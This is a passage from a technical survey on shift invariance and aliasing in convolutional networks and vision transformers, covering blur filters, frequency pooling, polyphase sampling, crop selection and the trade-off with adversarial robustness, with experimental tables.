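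They blame the nonlinear layers, since ReLU can undo the blur's protection, as in their blurred spike example. They also point out that filtering helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Part of that difference comes from augmentation, because the large CIFAR-10 gains are for networks trained without shifted images, whereas the ImageNet networks all trained on random crops. With augmentation, Bin-5 raised consistency by similar amounts, 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on ImageNet, but it removed about half of the remaining disagreements on CIFAR-10 and only a fifth on ImageNet. Image borders probably explain some of the rest, because Zhang used circular shifts and padding for CIFAR-10 and crop shifts for ImageNet.

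Azulay and Weiss caution that forcing invariance on every possible image might reduce accuracy on datasets with a strong photographer's bias, where an object's position is informative.

### Filtering only where the network cannot

A second criticism is that BlurPool blurs in places that do not need it. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* starts from the observation that a filter with a single weight can only rescale a feature map. It multiplies every frequency by the same number, so it cannot learn to blur, whereas larger filters can if that helps.

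ResNet subsamples without blurring in some of its skip connections, the shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Where a block halves the map's height and width, the shortcut uses a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, which ignores three quarters of the positions. The 7 × 7 filters in the network's first layer, by contrast, are large enough to learn a blur.

The experiments support this reasoning. The paper's ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.49% on ImageNet. Adding a three-weight blur after the convolution in only the strided shortcuts raised this to 77.15%, while the same blur in the first layer lowered it to 76.10%. Blurring in every convolutional layer lowered accuracy to 61.5% in the worst case. The best combination filtered every strided layer except the first and reached 77.47%.

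The paper also moves the blur to immediately after the convolution, before the ReLU. BlurPool filters the output of the ReLU, which removes fine detail that later filters could have used. Blurring earlier keeps the detail that the ReLU creates until the next subsampling step. This version had a mean corruption error of 70.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 73.4 for BlurPool with larger filters, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100.

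Filtering and augmentation improved accuracy more together than separately. With longer training, the ordinary network reached 77.36% accuracy. Filtering alone raised this to 77.76%, a strong augmentation recipe alone gave 77.32%, and the two together gave 78.45%. These experiments measured accuracy, not consistency under shifts, so they show that careful placement makes filtering a better regulariser, but not that it makes a network more stable.

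### Filters that adapt to the image

A fixed blur filters smooth sky and grass in the same way, although only the grass has much detail to alias. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed blur with a small convolutional block that predicts a separate filter for each location. The block divides the channels into eight groups, so that channels carrying similar information share a filter. Each filter's weights must be positive and sum to one. Such a filter can average its neighbourhood evenly, or leave the input unchanged by putting all its weight on the centre. The trained network blurred more around busy textures and less in smooth areas.

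| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Fixed 3 × 3 blur | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| Fixed 5 × 5 blur | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive 3 × 3 filter | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive 5 × 5 filter | 78.6% | 92.2% |

The larger fixed blur did not improve accuracy here, and the adaptive filters avoided that loss. They were only 0.2 to 0.4 points more consistent than a fixed blur of the same size. In a smaller test on ResNet-18, predicting one filter for the whole image did no better than a fixed blur, so most of the benefit comes from varying the filter across the image.

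A ResNet-101 with adaptive filters took 6.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary network. *Impact of Aliasing* argues that the extra block also adds trainable, nonlinear layers, so any gain in accuracy may not come from reduced aliasing. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) instead learns stronger blurs for deeper layers and adds an activation function with a built-in low-pass filter.

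### Pooling in the frequency domain

The filters so far let some harmful waves through and weaken some useful ones. *Frequency Pooling* (Zhendong Zhang, 2021) separates the two exactly by working on the waves directly. It uses the Fourier transform to rewrite a feature map as a list of waves, each with a height and a position. It then deletes every wave too short for the smaller grid and converts the rest back into a map.

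This preserves shifts because shifting a map by Δ only multiplies the Fourier coefficient of each wave k by e^(−2πikΔ/n), where n is the map's width. Deleting some of the waves therefore gives the same result before or after the shift. The output cannot move by half a position when the input moves by one, so the proof compares the outputs after interpolating them back to the original size.

When the output size is even, one wave lies exactly at the frequency limit of the new grid. Its samples do not determine its position, so the exact version of the method has to delete it too. Zhendong Zhang kept it in his experiments because losing it might reduce accuracy on small feature maps, and he judged the error from keeping it acceptable.

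The guarantee also fails when a network has two or more such layers. After the first, a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-position shift of the feature map, and a ReLU on that map is not equivariant to half-position shifts. The tests on a 200-class subset of ImageNet measure how consistent ResNet-50's predictions remain under diagonal shifts of up to 63 pixels.

| Padding in the convolutions | Ordinary pooling | Fixed blur | Frequency pooling |
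|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 80.17% | 82.26% | 82.63% |
| Circular | 87.97% | 87.77% | 91.01% |

With zero padding, frequency pooling was barely better than blurring. It was clearly better only with circular padding, which suggests that border effects had hidden most of its advantage.

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, make the same exact cut, but to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to pixel values. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the layer lowered accuracy slightly, from 95.08% to 94.66%, and made the network only marginally more robust. It improved robustness much more when they trained the network on images altered by a quick, one-step attack. Networks trained this way often fail against stronger attacks. Under a strong attack, a network with frequency pooling kept 36.7% accuracy, compared with 0.06% for one with BlurPool.

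A filter with an exact frequency cutoff can spread a spike along the whole row, as Azulay and Weiss's ideal filter did. Grabinski and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, find that pooling with a sharp cutoff is prone to artefacts from spectral leakage. A modified version was more robust to common corruptions at similar accuracy.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) introduces a layer that represents a feature map as a sum of smooth curves centred on the map's largest value. Because the centre moves with the image, the representation stays the same under circular shifts. The Gaussian weighting of the curves acts as a low-pass filter. The layer has no trainable parameters and gave 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and rotated handwritten digits. Singh and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet.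 Their proof relies on the largest value moving with the image, so a map with two equal maxima, like the one in the running example, would need a further rule for choosing between them.

### Removing aliasing from the nonlinear layers

Even a perfect filter before every stride leaves the aliasing that nonlinear functions cause. Michaeli and colleagues designed the alias-free convnet, AFC, to remove that as well. The difficulty is easiest to see with squaring, the simplest nonlinear function, because

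cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt).

Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and the new wave may be too short for the grid to represent. The table shows a wave three positions long, on a ring of three positions, moved half a position to the right. The first route squares the stored values directly. The second doubles the resolution by interpolation, squares the values, removes every wave too short for the original grid, and returns to that grid.

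| Step | Original | Shifted half a position |
|---|---|---|
| Stored wave | 1 −0.5 −0.5 | 0.5 0.5 −1 |
| Squared directly | 1 0.25 0.25 | 0.25 0.25 1 |
| Upsampled by two | 1 0.5 −0.5 −1 −0.5 0.5 | 0.5 1 0.5 −0.5 −1 −0.5 |
| Then squared | 1 0.25 0.25 1 0.25 0.25 | 0.25 1 0.25 0.25 1 0.25 |
| Then filtered | 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 | 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 |
| Then downsampled | 0.5 0.5 0.5 | 0.5 0.5 0.5 |

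The direct route gives the wrong result. Moving 1, 0.25, 0.25 by half a position should give 0.75, 0.75, 0, but squaring the shifted wave gives 0.25, 0.25, 1. The second route correctly gives the same constant with or without the shift. Squaring doubles the wave's frequency, and the doubled frequency is too high for the original grid to represent, so only the average remains.

The method works for any polynomial. Let F be the highest frequency that the original grid can hold. A polynomial of degree d creates frequencies up to dF. Upsampling by a factor u raises the grid's limit to uF, and frequencies above that limit fold back to as low as 2uF − dF. The frequencies up to F stay free of aliasing if 2uF − dF is at least F, so u must be at least (d + 1)/2. This minimum is 1.5 for a quadratic, and AFC upsamples by 2. No finite factor is enough for ReLU, or for GELU, the smoother function that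 ConvNeXt uses.

AFC therefore replaces each GELU in ConvNeXt with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients are learned separately for each channel. Polynomial activations can make training unstable because their outputs grow quickly. Michaeli and colleagues started the coefficients close to GELU's curve and had to search for a suitable scale. In an otherwise standard ConvNeXt, the quadratic reached 81.98% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.1% for GELU.

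The remaining changes address the other layers that cause aliasing. AFC uses circular padding and an exact frequency cut before each stride. Layer normalisation in ConvNeXt divides each position by its own standard deviation and so acts as another nonlinear function, so AFC divides the whole layer by one number instead. The table shows the changes added one at a time.

| Cumulative change | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
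|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with circular padding | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Quadratic activation | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Exact filter before each stride | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra activation before the first filter | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Alias-free normalisation | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Upsampling around each activation | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows that a badly placed filter can reduce accuracy. ConvNeXt has no nonlinear layer before its first stride, so filtering there blurs the photograph itself. Adding an activation before the filter recovered most of the lost accuracy, probably because the activation can turn fine detail into coarser patterns that pass through the filter. The last two rows support Azulay and Weiss's objection. With every stride filtered exactly, 3% of predictions still changed, and only upsampling around the activations removed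 those changes.

### What the alias-free design guarantees and costs

AFC's output stays the same under every circular shift, whole or fractional, for any image and any weights. The guarantee for fractional shifts assumes ideal interpolation. Michaeli and colleagues argue that this is realistic for optics, because a lens cannot transmit detail above a certain frequency and camera makers match the sensor to that limit. However, a camera's processing is nonlinear and may introduce aliasing before the network receives the image.

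The guarantee does not cover crop shifts, because they bring in new pixels, but AFC did better than the other networks in those tests too. Its worst-case accuracy was also more than four points higher when the images had black borders and the shifts used bilinear interpolation, which breaks the proof's assumptions.

A built-in guarantee helped more on unfamiliar images. Michaeli and colleagues searched for harmful fractional shifts on ImageNet-C. As the corruptions became more severe, networks without the guarantee lost a growing share of their accuracy to such shifts, from about 5% to as much as 23%, while AFC lost none. This matches Azulay and Weiss's finding about untypical photographs.

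The alias-free network is 1.08 points less accurate than ConvNeXt and needs much more computation. Training took 418 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 84 for ConvNeXt, and classifying an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. Most of the extra time goes into the upsampling and downsampling around each activation. Specialised code might reduce it, since an image generator that uses a similar scheme trained about ten times faster with a custom routine. Michaeli and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the normalisation layer and suggest that a wider or deeper network might recover it. The quadratic activation may also suit some architectures better than others. In the later *Alias-Free ViT*, polynomials reduced a transformer's accuracy significantly, so the design keeps GELU, although this limits consistency to about 99%.

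### Why most classifiers do without

*An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) recommended anti-aliasing filters as a standard component because they were simple, added little computation and did no harm in any setting it tested. Mainstream designs have largely not adopted them. ConvNeXt, for example, used ordinary strided convolutions in 2022, three years after BlurPool.

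One reason is that aliasing rarely shows up in the score developers try to improve. Grabinski and colleagues write that the field "broadly neglected" the problem because poor sampling did not seem to affect accuracy. *Impact of Aliasing* adds that, once large datasets were available, many practitioners came to believe that networks could learn such properties without help. Zhang's experiment with a trainable blur counts against that belief, but developers who care mainly about accuracy have little reason to test whether the belief is true.

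The size of the gains probably matters as well. A larger network or a better training recipe can also add a point of accuracy, and larger modern networks such as ConvNeXt-L are already fairly stable. The complete remedy requires more than six times as much computation at test time and still does not guarantee stability when a camera moves.

Filtering has found more use in networks that generate images. Zhang notes that StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, already blurred before subsampling in its discriminator, the part trained to tell generated images from real ones. A later version also filtered around its nonlinear layers. According to Michaeli and colleagues, its designers had found that aliasing separated fine texture from the objects it belonged to, which disrupted smooth video.

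## Choosing the sampling grid or the crop from the image itself

Blurring a feature map before each stride makes its even and odd positions more alike, but the layer still keeps the same positions wherever the object lies. Other methods leave the values unchanged and use them to choose which positions to keep, so the choice moves with the image. Inside a CNN, this gives exact invariance to whole-pixel circular shifts. Using the same approach on the photograph before it enters the network gives a weaker guarantee that also covers crop shifts.

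### Adaptive polyphase sampling

A stride of 2 splits a row into two interleaved halves, the values at even positions and the values at odd positions, which are called polyphase components in signal processing. An ordinary layer always keeps the even half. In Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), the layer keeps the half with the larger norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).

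| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 3 1 2 | 2 0 3 1 |
| Even positions | 0 1 (norm 1) | 2 3 (norm 3.61) |
| Odd positions | 3 2 (norm 3.61) | 0 1 (norm 1) |
| Sum with plain stride 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Half that APS keeps | 3 2 | 2 3 |
| Sum with APS | 5 | 5 |

A circular shift by one swaps the two halves and may also rotate one of them. The norm doesn't depend on a half's label or the order of its values, so the layer keeps the same half both times, and its two outputs are either identical or circular shifts of each other. Circular convolution and ReLU preserve that relationship, so the next APS layer starts from the same situation, and global average pooling removes any remaining shift. ReLU was harmful after a blur because the two sampled maps were similar but not equal, whereas here they contain the same numbers.

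In two dimensions, a stride of s gives s² possible sampling grids. All channels must share one grid, so the norm used to select it is computed over all channels together. If the grid were selected separately for each channel, a shift could move one channel's output by one position and leave another's in place, and the next filter would receive a different combination of values.

The argument holds only if the ring's length is a multiple of the stride. On a ring of five positions, 4 and 0 are neighbours, so a shift no longer swaps even and odd positions. The usual 224-pixel input meets this condition at all five halvings, but the 225-pixel input that evens out zero padding does not. The norms must also differ. In one ImageNet test, 10 of 50,000 images had two components with equal norms, and consistency was 99.98% instead of 100%. Chaman and Dokmanić suggest adding a different norm to the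 criterion to make ties rarer.

Their ImageNet results for ResNet-18, with circular padding and circular shifts of up to 32 pixels, were as follows.

| Downsampling | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.88% | 80.39% |
| Five-weight blur | 66.85% | 87.88% |
| APS | 67.05% | 100% |
| Two-weight blur, then APS | 67.60% | 100% |

APS raised accuracy by about two points, but these networks were trained without random crops, which alone add several points to a ResNet-18's accuracy. Some of the gain from APS would probably disappear under a standard training recipe that includes random crops.

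APS removes the instability but not the aliasing. In the earlier example, the dense maximum 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 has an average of 0.75, but APS keeps 1 1 1 1, with an average of 1, whether or not the signal has moved. This remaining error may be why a light blur before APS improved accuracy a little further.

Because the guarantee does not depend on the weights, the APS network's consistency was 100% even before training. It stayed at 100% when Chaman and Dokmanić tested the trained network on unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 test photographs turned upside down. On the same images, consistency fell from 98.19% to 89.21% for a network with a five-weight blur and from 97.84% to 84.94% for a network trained on shifted images. The APS network classified only 44.79% of the upside-down photographs correctly, slightly fewer than the blurred network's 46.21%, and gave the same wrong answer at every position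 for the rest.

### Learning which grid to keep

Keeping the half with the smaller norm would work just as well for invariance. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. A small convolutional network, with the same weights for every component, scores each component by averaging its output over all positions, so circularly shifting a component doesn't change its score. The layer keeps the component with the highest score. Shifting the input swaps the components along with their scores, so the choice is consistent for any weights. APS is the special case in which the score is the norm.

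Selecting a single component gives the scoring network no useful gradient, so during training the layer outputs a weighted mixture of the components, with some random noise in the weights. The mixture gradually sharpens until one component has nearly all the weight.

On ImageNet with circular shifts, learning the rule raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.05% to 67.39% without a blur, from 67.60% to 68.45% with a two-weight blur, and from 69.02% to 69.11% with the adaptive filters of Zou and colleagues. The learned rule differs from APS. In a trained ResNet-101, it chose the component with the largest norm only 20.57% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four, and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found no pattern that explained its choices. Replacing it with APS after training cut accuracy from 78.8% to 0.1%, so the later layers had learned to depend on it. Since two very different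 rules give accuracies within a percentage point of each other, choosing the grid consistently seems to matter much more than which grid the layer keeps.

The gains also shrink once the shifts are realistic. With zero padding, random crops in training and crop shifts in testing, ResNet-50 gave these results:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.16% | 89.20% |
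| Three-weight blur | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| Three-weight blur and learned sampling | 77.14% | 91.43% |

When the crop shifts, a layer that removes every failure under circular shifts removes only about one in seventeen of the failures that remain after blurring. The rest presumably come from the borders and from the pixels that enter and leave the crop.

The same idea extends to segmentation, where the output should move with the image. The network records which grid each layer kept and later returns the values to their original positions. On PASCAL VOC, a standard segmentation benchmark, this raised the share of pixels that kept their label after a circular shift from 95.42% to 100%. APS with ordinary upsampling reached 96.70%.

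Choosing a grid takes time because the layer computes every candidate before discarding most of them. A ResNet-101 with blurring took 68.7 milliseconds to classify a batch of 32 images. APS raised that to 77.7 milliseconds, and the learned rule raised it to 83.6.

### Centring on the largest value

Gaussian-Hermite sampling, the layer by Singh and colleagues described earlier, moves its origin to the largest value in the feature map instead of choosing between grids. The layer's smooth curves are stored in a fixed matrix Q. An ordinary transform of a map F would be QFQᵀ, up to a constant, and would change when F shifts. Sliding the curves in Q to the largest value makes the product the same for every circular shift of F. The layer then rebuilds a smaller map from this product.

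The output of Singh and colleagues' method stays the same when the input shifts, whereas APS may return a shifted copy. When they downsampled a 32 × 32 photograph and its shifted version, the absolute difference between the two results was 2.77 for max pooling, 0.70 for blurring, 0.48 for APS and 0.00 for their method. Most networks gain nothing from this improvement over APS, since global average pooling ignores the shift that APS leaves. With the new method, a segmentation network would have to store the object's position separately. If two values tie for the maximum, Singh and colleagues propose comparing the neighbourhoods around them.

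On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 95.54%, against 94.48% for APS, but the two methods were level on the smaller ResNet-20. The APS accuracies they list match, to the second decimal, those Chaman and Dokmanić had published for APS with a five-weight blur. The networks may therefore not have been trained under identical conditions, so a one-point lead is weak evidence. Their layer takes about as long as APS, and each takes roughly ten times as long as max pooling.

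### Robust inference by crop selection

All of these proofs assume circular shifts. Shifman and Weiss designed Robust Inference by Crop Selection (RICS) for crop shifts. It works on the photograph and does not change the network, so it needs no training.

1. Give every k × k crop of the n × n image a score that depends only on the pixels in the crop.
2. Discard the crops at the edge of the range, and any crop that does not score higher than all eight of its neighbours.
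3. Pass the remaining crop with the highest score to the classifier.

A patch of the scene keeps its score when the camera moves, so if the highest-scoring patch is still in view and no new patch scores higher, the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as before. Choosing the same crop each time is enough to keep the prediction unchanged, even if the crop frames the object poorly.

Shifman and Weiss tried two scores. The first multiplies the crop by a crop-sized filter of fixed random numbers, adds up the products and applies a modulo operation, which keeps only a remainder. This breaks up the smooth variation in score between neighbouring crops, and the result does not indicate where objects are. The second uses a "Mexican hat" filter, positive in the middle and negative around it, which responds to blobs that stand out from their surroundings. They start with a broad filter, with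 a standard deviation of 50 pixels, and switch to a narrower one if the scores have no peak away from the edge.

The guarantee comes from counting. In an image 224 pixels wide, the left edge of a 140-pixel crop can lie in 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 columns. If the view may move by one pixel either way, the possible views together allow 87 columns, and 83 of these are available in every view. The same is true of the rows. All the views together therefore contain 87² = 7,569 crops, of which 83² = 6,889 appear in every one. If the highest-scoring crop of the whole collection is among the 6,889, every view selects it and no one-pixel shift can change the output. If that crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability is

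(83/87)² ≈ 91%.

For shifts of up to Δ pixels in each direction, the worst-case robustness is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

A similar count gives a lower bound on consistency under a random shift. For one pixel, the bound is 95.4%. Real scores should be higher, because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. The table shows the worst-case figures for DINOv2 on 1,000 ImageNet images, in percent.

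| Model | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 93.45 | 62.42 | 84.16 | 26.91 |
| With RICS, random filter | 82.66 | 98.68 | 94.73 | 89.88 | 61.47 |
| With RICS, Mexican hat | 82.43 | 98.78 | 95.14 | 89.45 | 63.08 |
| Lower bound | – | 91.02 | 91.02 | 42.31 | 42.31 |

RICS almost closes the large gap in the nearest-neighbour test for one-pixel shifts, but it lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. The random filter does practically as well as the Mexican hat, which again suggests that choosing the crop consistently matters more than which crop the rule chooses.

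Shifman and Weiss call the loss of accuracy negligible for any base classifier, but they report larger losses for other models. ConvNeXt-L fell from 83.47% to 78.93% with the Mexican hat and to 78.10% with the random filter. A 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of a 224-pixel image, and DINOv2 seems to tolerate that better than ConvNeXt-L. Larger crops would preserve more accuracy but leave fewer positions to choose from. Selecting a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, which is close to the standard test procedure, leaves 33 columns and lowers the one-pixel guarantee to (31/35)², or 78%.

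The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, although Shifman and Weiss think that enlarging the image before choosing the crop could extend it to fractional ones. It also weakens quickly as the shift grows, falling to 42% for nine pixels. It assumes an idealised score whose maximum is equally likely to fall on any crop of any image, which no fixed formula achieves. On a photograph of clear sky every crop scores almost the same, and a Mexican hat filter gives some places higher scores by design. The measured results all lie above the bound, so the idealisation does little harm on ordinary photographs, but strictly the theorem applies only to the idealised algorithm.

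The guarantee becomes exact for circular shifts if crops may wrap around the edges. A shifted image then contains the same n² crops as the original, so any deterministic score selects the same one unless there is a tie. This holds for any crop size. With this version, DINOv2 had 83.93% accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set, compared with about 84.1% without it.

### What exact invariance costs

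In tests of APS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, exact invariance raised accuracy. Those tests compared APS with an unstable network, so they leave open whether an invariant network would do better still if it could use position. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, tested this with a small alias-free vision transformer. The network has no information about patch position, which makes it almost exactly invariant to circular shifts. They added a code for each patch's position at the start of training, reduced its strength to zero over 320 epochs, and trained for 80 more without it. In a variant, they kept the code at test time.

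| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy after random circular shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| Invariant throughout | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Position code in training only | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Position code in training and testing | 71.4% | 70.3% |

The strictly invariant network was 0.8 points less accurate on unshifted photographs than the network that kept the code. Using the code only during training recovered 0.5 of those points, so most of the loss came from the difficulty of training an invariant network. The remaining 0.3 points may reflect the value of position itself, since photographs do not really wrap around. These figures are averages over two runs with a spread of about 0.1 points, so the split is approximate. Michaeli and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no guarantee that the temporary code helps, and their gains on other architectures varied.

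### Tension with small changes to pixels

The attacks discussed so far only move the image, but most research on adversarial attacks allows changes to every pixel that are too small to see. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* argues that invariance to circular shifts can make a network easier to fool with such changes.

Its main example has two classes with one image each, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let each image have d pixels. The Euclidean distance between the two images is 2, so fooling a classifier whose boundary is halfway between them takes a change of length at least 1.

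A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it must recognise the white dot anywhere, its score with the dot at position i is the weight wᵢ, so unequal weights make some positions easier to confuse with the black dot than others. The best choice is equal weights, which means the classifier measures only average brightness. If the weight vector has length 1, each weight is 1/√d. The two classes then score 1/√d and −1/√d, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 2/√d. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening every pixel of a white-dot image by 1/d, a change of length 1/√d, or about 0.0045 for a 224 × 224 image. Moving the dot by one pixel is a much larger change, of length 1.41, but it leaves the score the same.

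The paper proves that any shift-invariant linear classifier can separate classes only by their average brightness. It also proves that very wide two-layer networks with convolution and global average pooling learn this rule for the two dots, while fully connected ones keep a constant gap. Small trained networks behaved as predicted.

A nonlinear classifier can be invariant without having this weakness. For example, adding the brightest and darkest pixel values gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one, wherever the dot is. An attacker needs a change of length about 0.71 to bring this sum to zero, whatever the image size. The weakness therefore comes from the rule these networks learn, and whether larger networks learn similar rules is an empirical question.

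In the most controlled experiment, the paper trained one-layer networks with 28 × 28 filters on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and varied only the circular padding. Without padding, the filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected, and its consistency was 18%. With the most padding, consistency reached 98%. The networks with higher consistency were less robust to attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet had the lowest consistency of the CNNs tested (78%, against more than 85% for the others) and was the most robust. Two vision transformers were less consistent and more robust than two ResNets. The ImageNet models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons add little to the digits experiment.

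A synthetic experiment suggests when the conflict arises. Each class contained 50 signals of 2,000 values. The table gives the average length of the change needed to fool each network.

| Signals | Fully connected | Shift-invariant CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

The shifted copies of a random signal span the full 2,000-dimensional space, so requiring every copy to keep its label leaves the classes close together. The shifted copies of a wave are all mixtures of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so they span only two dimensions, and the invariant network was more robust on waves. Photographs fall between these extremes.

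Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) studied the conflict in *Can we have it all?* by training CNNs, including rotation-equivariant ones, on images with progressively larger random rotations and shifts. The networks became more stable under those transformations but easier to fool with small pixel changes. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, had the opposite effect. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 180 degrees and attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

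| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotation | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Random rotations | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Both together | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other did not help, because the network lost what it had learned first. Raising the rotation range and the attack strength together each time the learning rate fell worked better. Compared with training on both at full strength, it gained about 12 points on unaltered images and 9 on rotated ones, and did slightly better under attack. The two goals still conflict somewhat, since adversarial training alone was almost 8 points better under attack.

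Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simplified setting. Each example has one reliable value, which matches the label with probability p, and many values that are each weakly correlated with the label. The transformation rearranges the weak values and leaves the reliable one in place. A classifier with accuracy A under attack has an accuracy of at most (1 − A) × p/(1 − p) on transformed examples. With p = 0.75, a classifier with 70% accuracy under attack can reach at most 90% on transformed examples, and raising the accuracy under attack to 75% lowers that limit to 75%.

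The theorem limits accuracy on transformed examples, not invariance. A classifier that uses only the reliable value is perfectly invariant, and it is perfectly robust as long as the attack is too small to reverse that value. It is less accurate because it ignores the faint values that an attacker can easily shift. The result is closer to the known conflict between accuracy and robustness than to one between robustness and symmetry.

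Later work on built-in symmetry reports the opposite effect. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to CNNs and found them more accurate under adversarial attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. This does not refute the results on shifts, because both the modified and the ordinary networks use convolution and the experiment varies only the other symmetries. Their theory is also weaker than their conclusion. They prove that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to small changes to an image and to its rotated copies, but a network that is easy to fool at every angle also meets that condition.

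## Why vision transformers are sensitive to the patch grid

A CNN shrinks its feature maps in several stages, and each stage removes some of its shift invariance. A vision transformer does most of its shrinking in one step at the start, when it cuts the image into square patches. Gruver and colleagues traced the largest share of the transformer's equivariance error to this step.

### From pixels to tokens

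An ordinary vision transformer classifies an image as follows.

1. Cut the image into p × p squares, called patches, that do not overlap. With p = 16, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
2. Flatten each patch into a list of numbers and multiply it by a learned matrix. The result is a vector called a token, and this step is the patch embedding.
3. Add a vector to each token that depends on the patch's place in the grid. This is the positional encoding.
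4. Pass the tokens through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately.
5. Compute the class scores, either from the average of all the tokens or from an extra "class token" that gathers information from the others.

Attention multiplies the tokens by three learned matrices to produce queries Q, keys K and values V, with one row per token. Its output is

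softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each token's output is therefore a weighted average of the values, and the tokens whose keys best match its query get the largest weights.

This formula does not use the tokens' positions. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) points out that reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Attention over all tokens is therefore equivariant to any circular shift by whole tokens. The sensitivity to shifts comes from the patch embedding and the positional encoding.

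### The patch embedding is a convolution with a large stride

Multiplying every patch by the same matrix is the same as sliding a set of p × p filters over the image in steps of p pixels, which is a convolution with stride p. The table shows a row of eight pixels, patches of four pixels, and one filter with weights 1, −1, 1, −1.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one | Shifted by four |
|---|---|---|---|
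| Pixels | 0 3 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 3 1 2 |
| Patches | (0 3 1 2) (0 0 0 0) | (0 0 3 1) (2 0 0 0) | (0 0 0 0) (0 3 1 2) |
| Tokens | −4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, −4 |

Suppose a vision transformer splits a row of eight pixels into two patches of four. A circular shift of one pixel changes the contents of both patches and so gives different tokens, while a shift of four pixels gives the original tokens in a different order. With 16×16-pixel patches, only one in 256 whole-pixel circular shifts of an image leaves the patches intact, because the shift must be a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically.

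The patch embedding can preserve all the detail in a patch, since a 16 × 16 colour patch contains 768 numbers, the same as a token in the widely used ViT-Base. But the same object can reach the attention layers in 256 different forms, depending on how it lines up with the grid, and the network has to learn that they all represent the same object.

Shifman and Weiss show that DINOv2 has learned this imperfectly. They moved a 224-pixel crop sideways across a 256-pixel photograph of a golf ball, one pixel at a time, and recorded the probability that DINOv2 gave to "golf ball" at each of 32 positions. The ball stayed in view throughout, but the probability changed sharply within a few pixels. For photographs of a black widow spider, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier, the probability rose and fell repeatedly as the crop moved. In another test, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a lens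 cap switched among four training images over 1,024 crops.

Shifman and Weiss attribute the oscillations to the non-overlapping patches. If so, the pattern should roughly repeat every 14 pixels, the width of DINOv2's patches, because the image then lines up with the grid as before. They chose these photographs as illustrations, so the curves do not show how common such swings are. Their comparison of models gives a better idea. For an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, the nearest neighbour stayed the same under all eight one-pixel shifts in 37.2% of images, the lowest share of any model they tested. The share was 46.3% for ResNet-50, which has similar accuracy.

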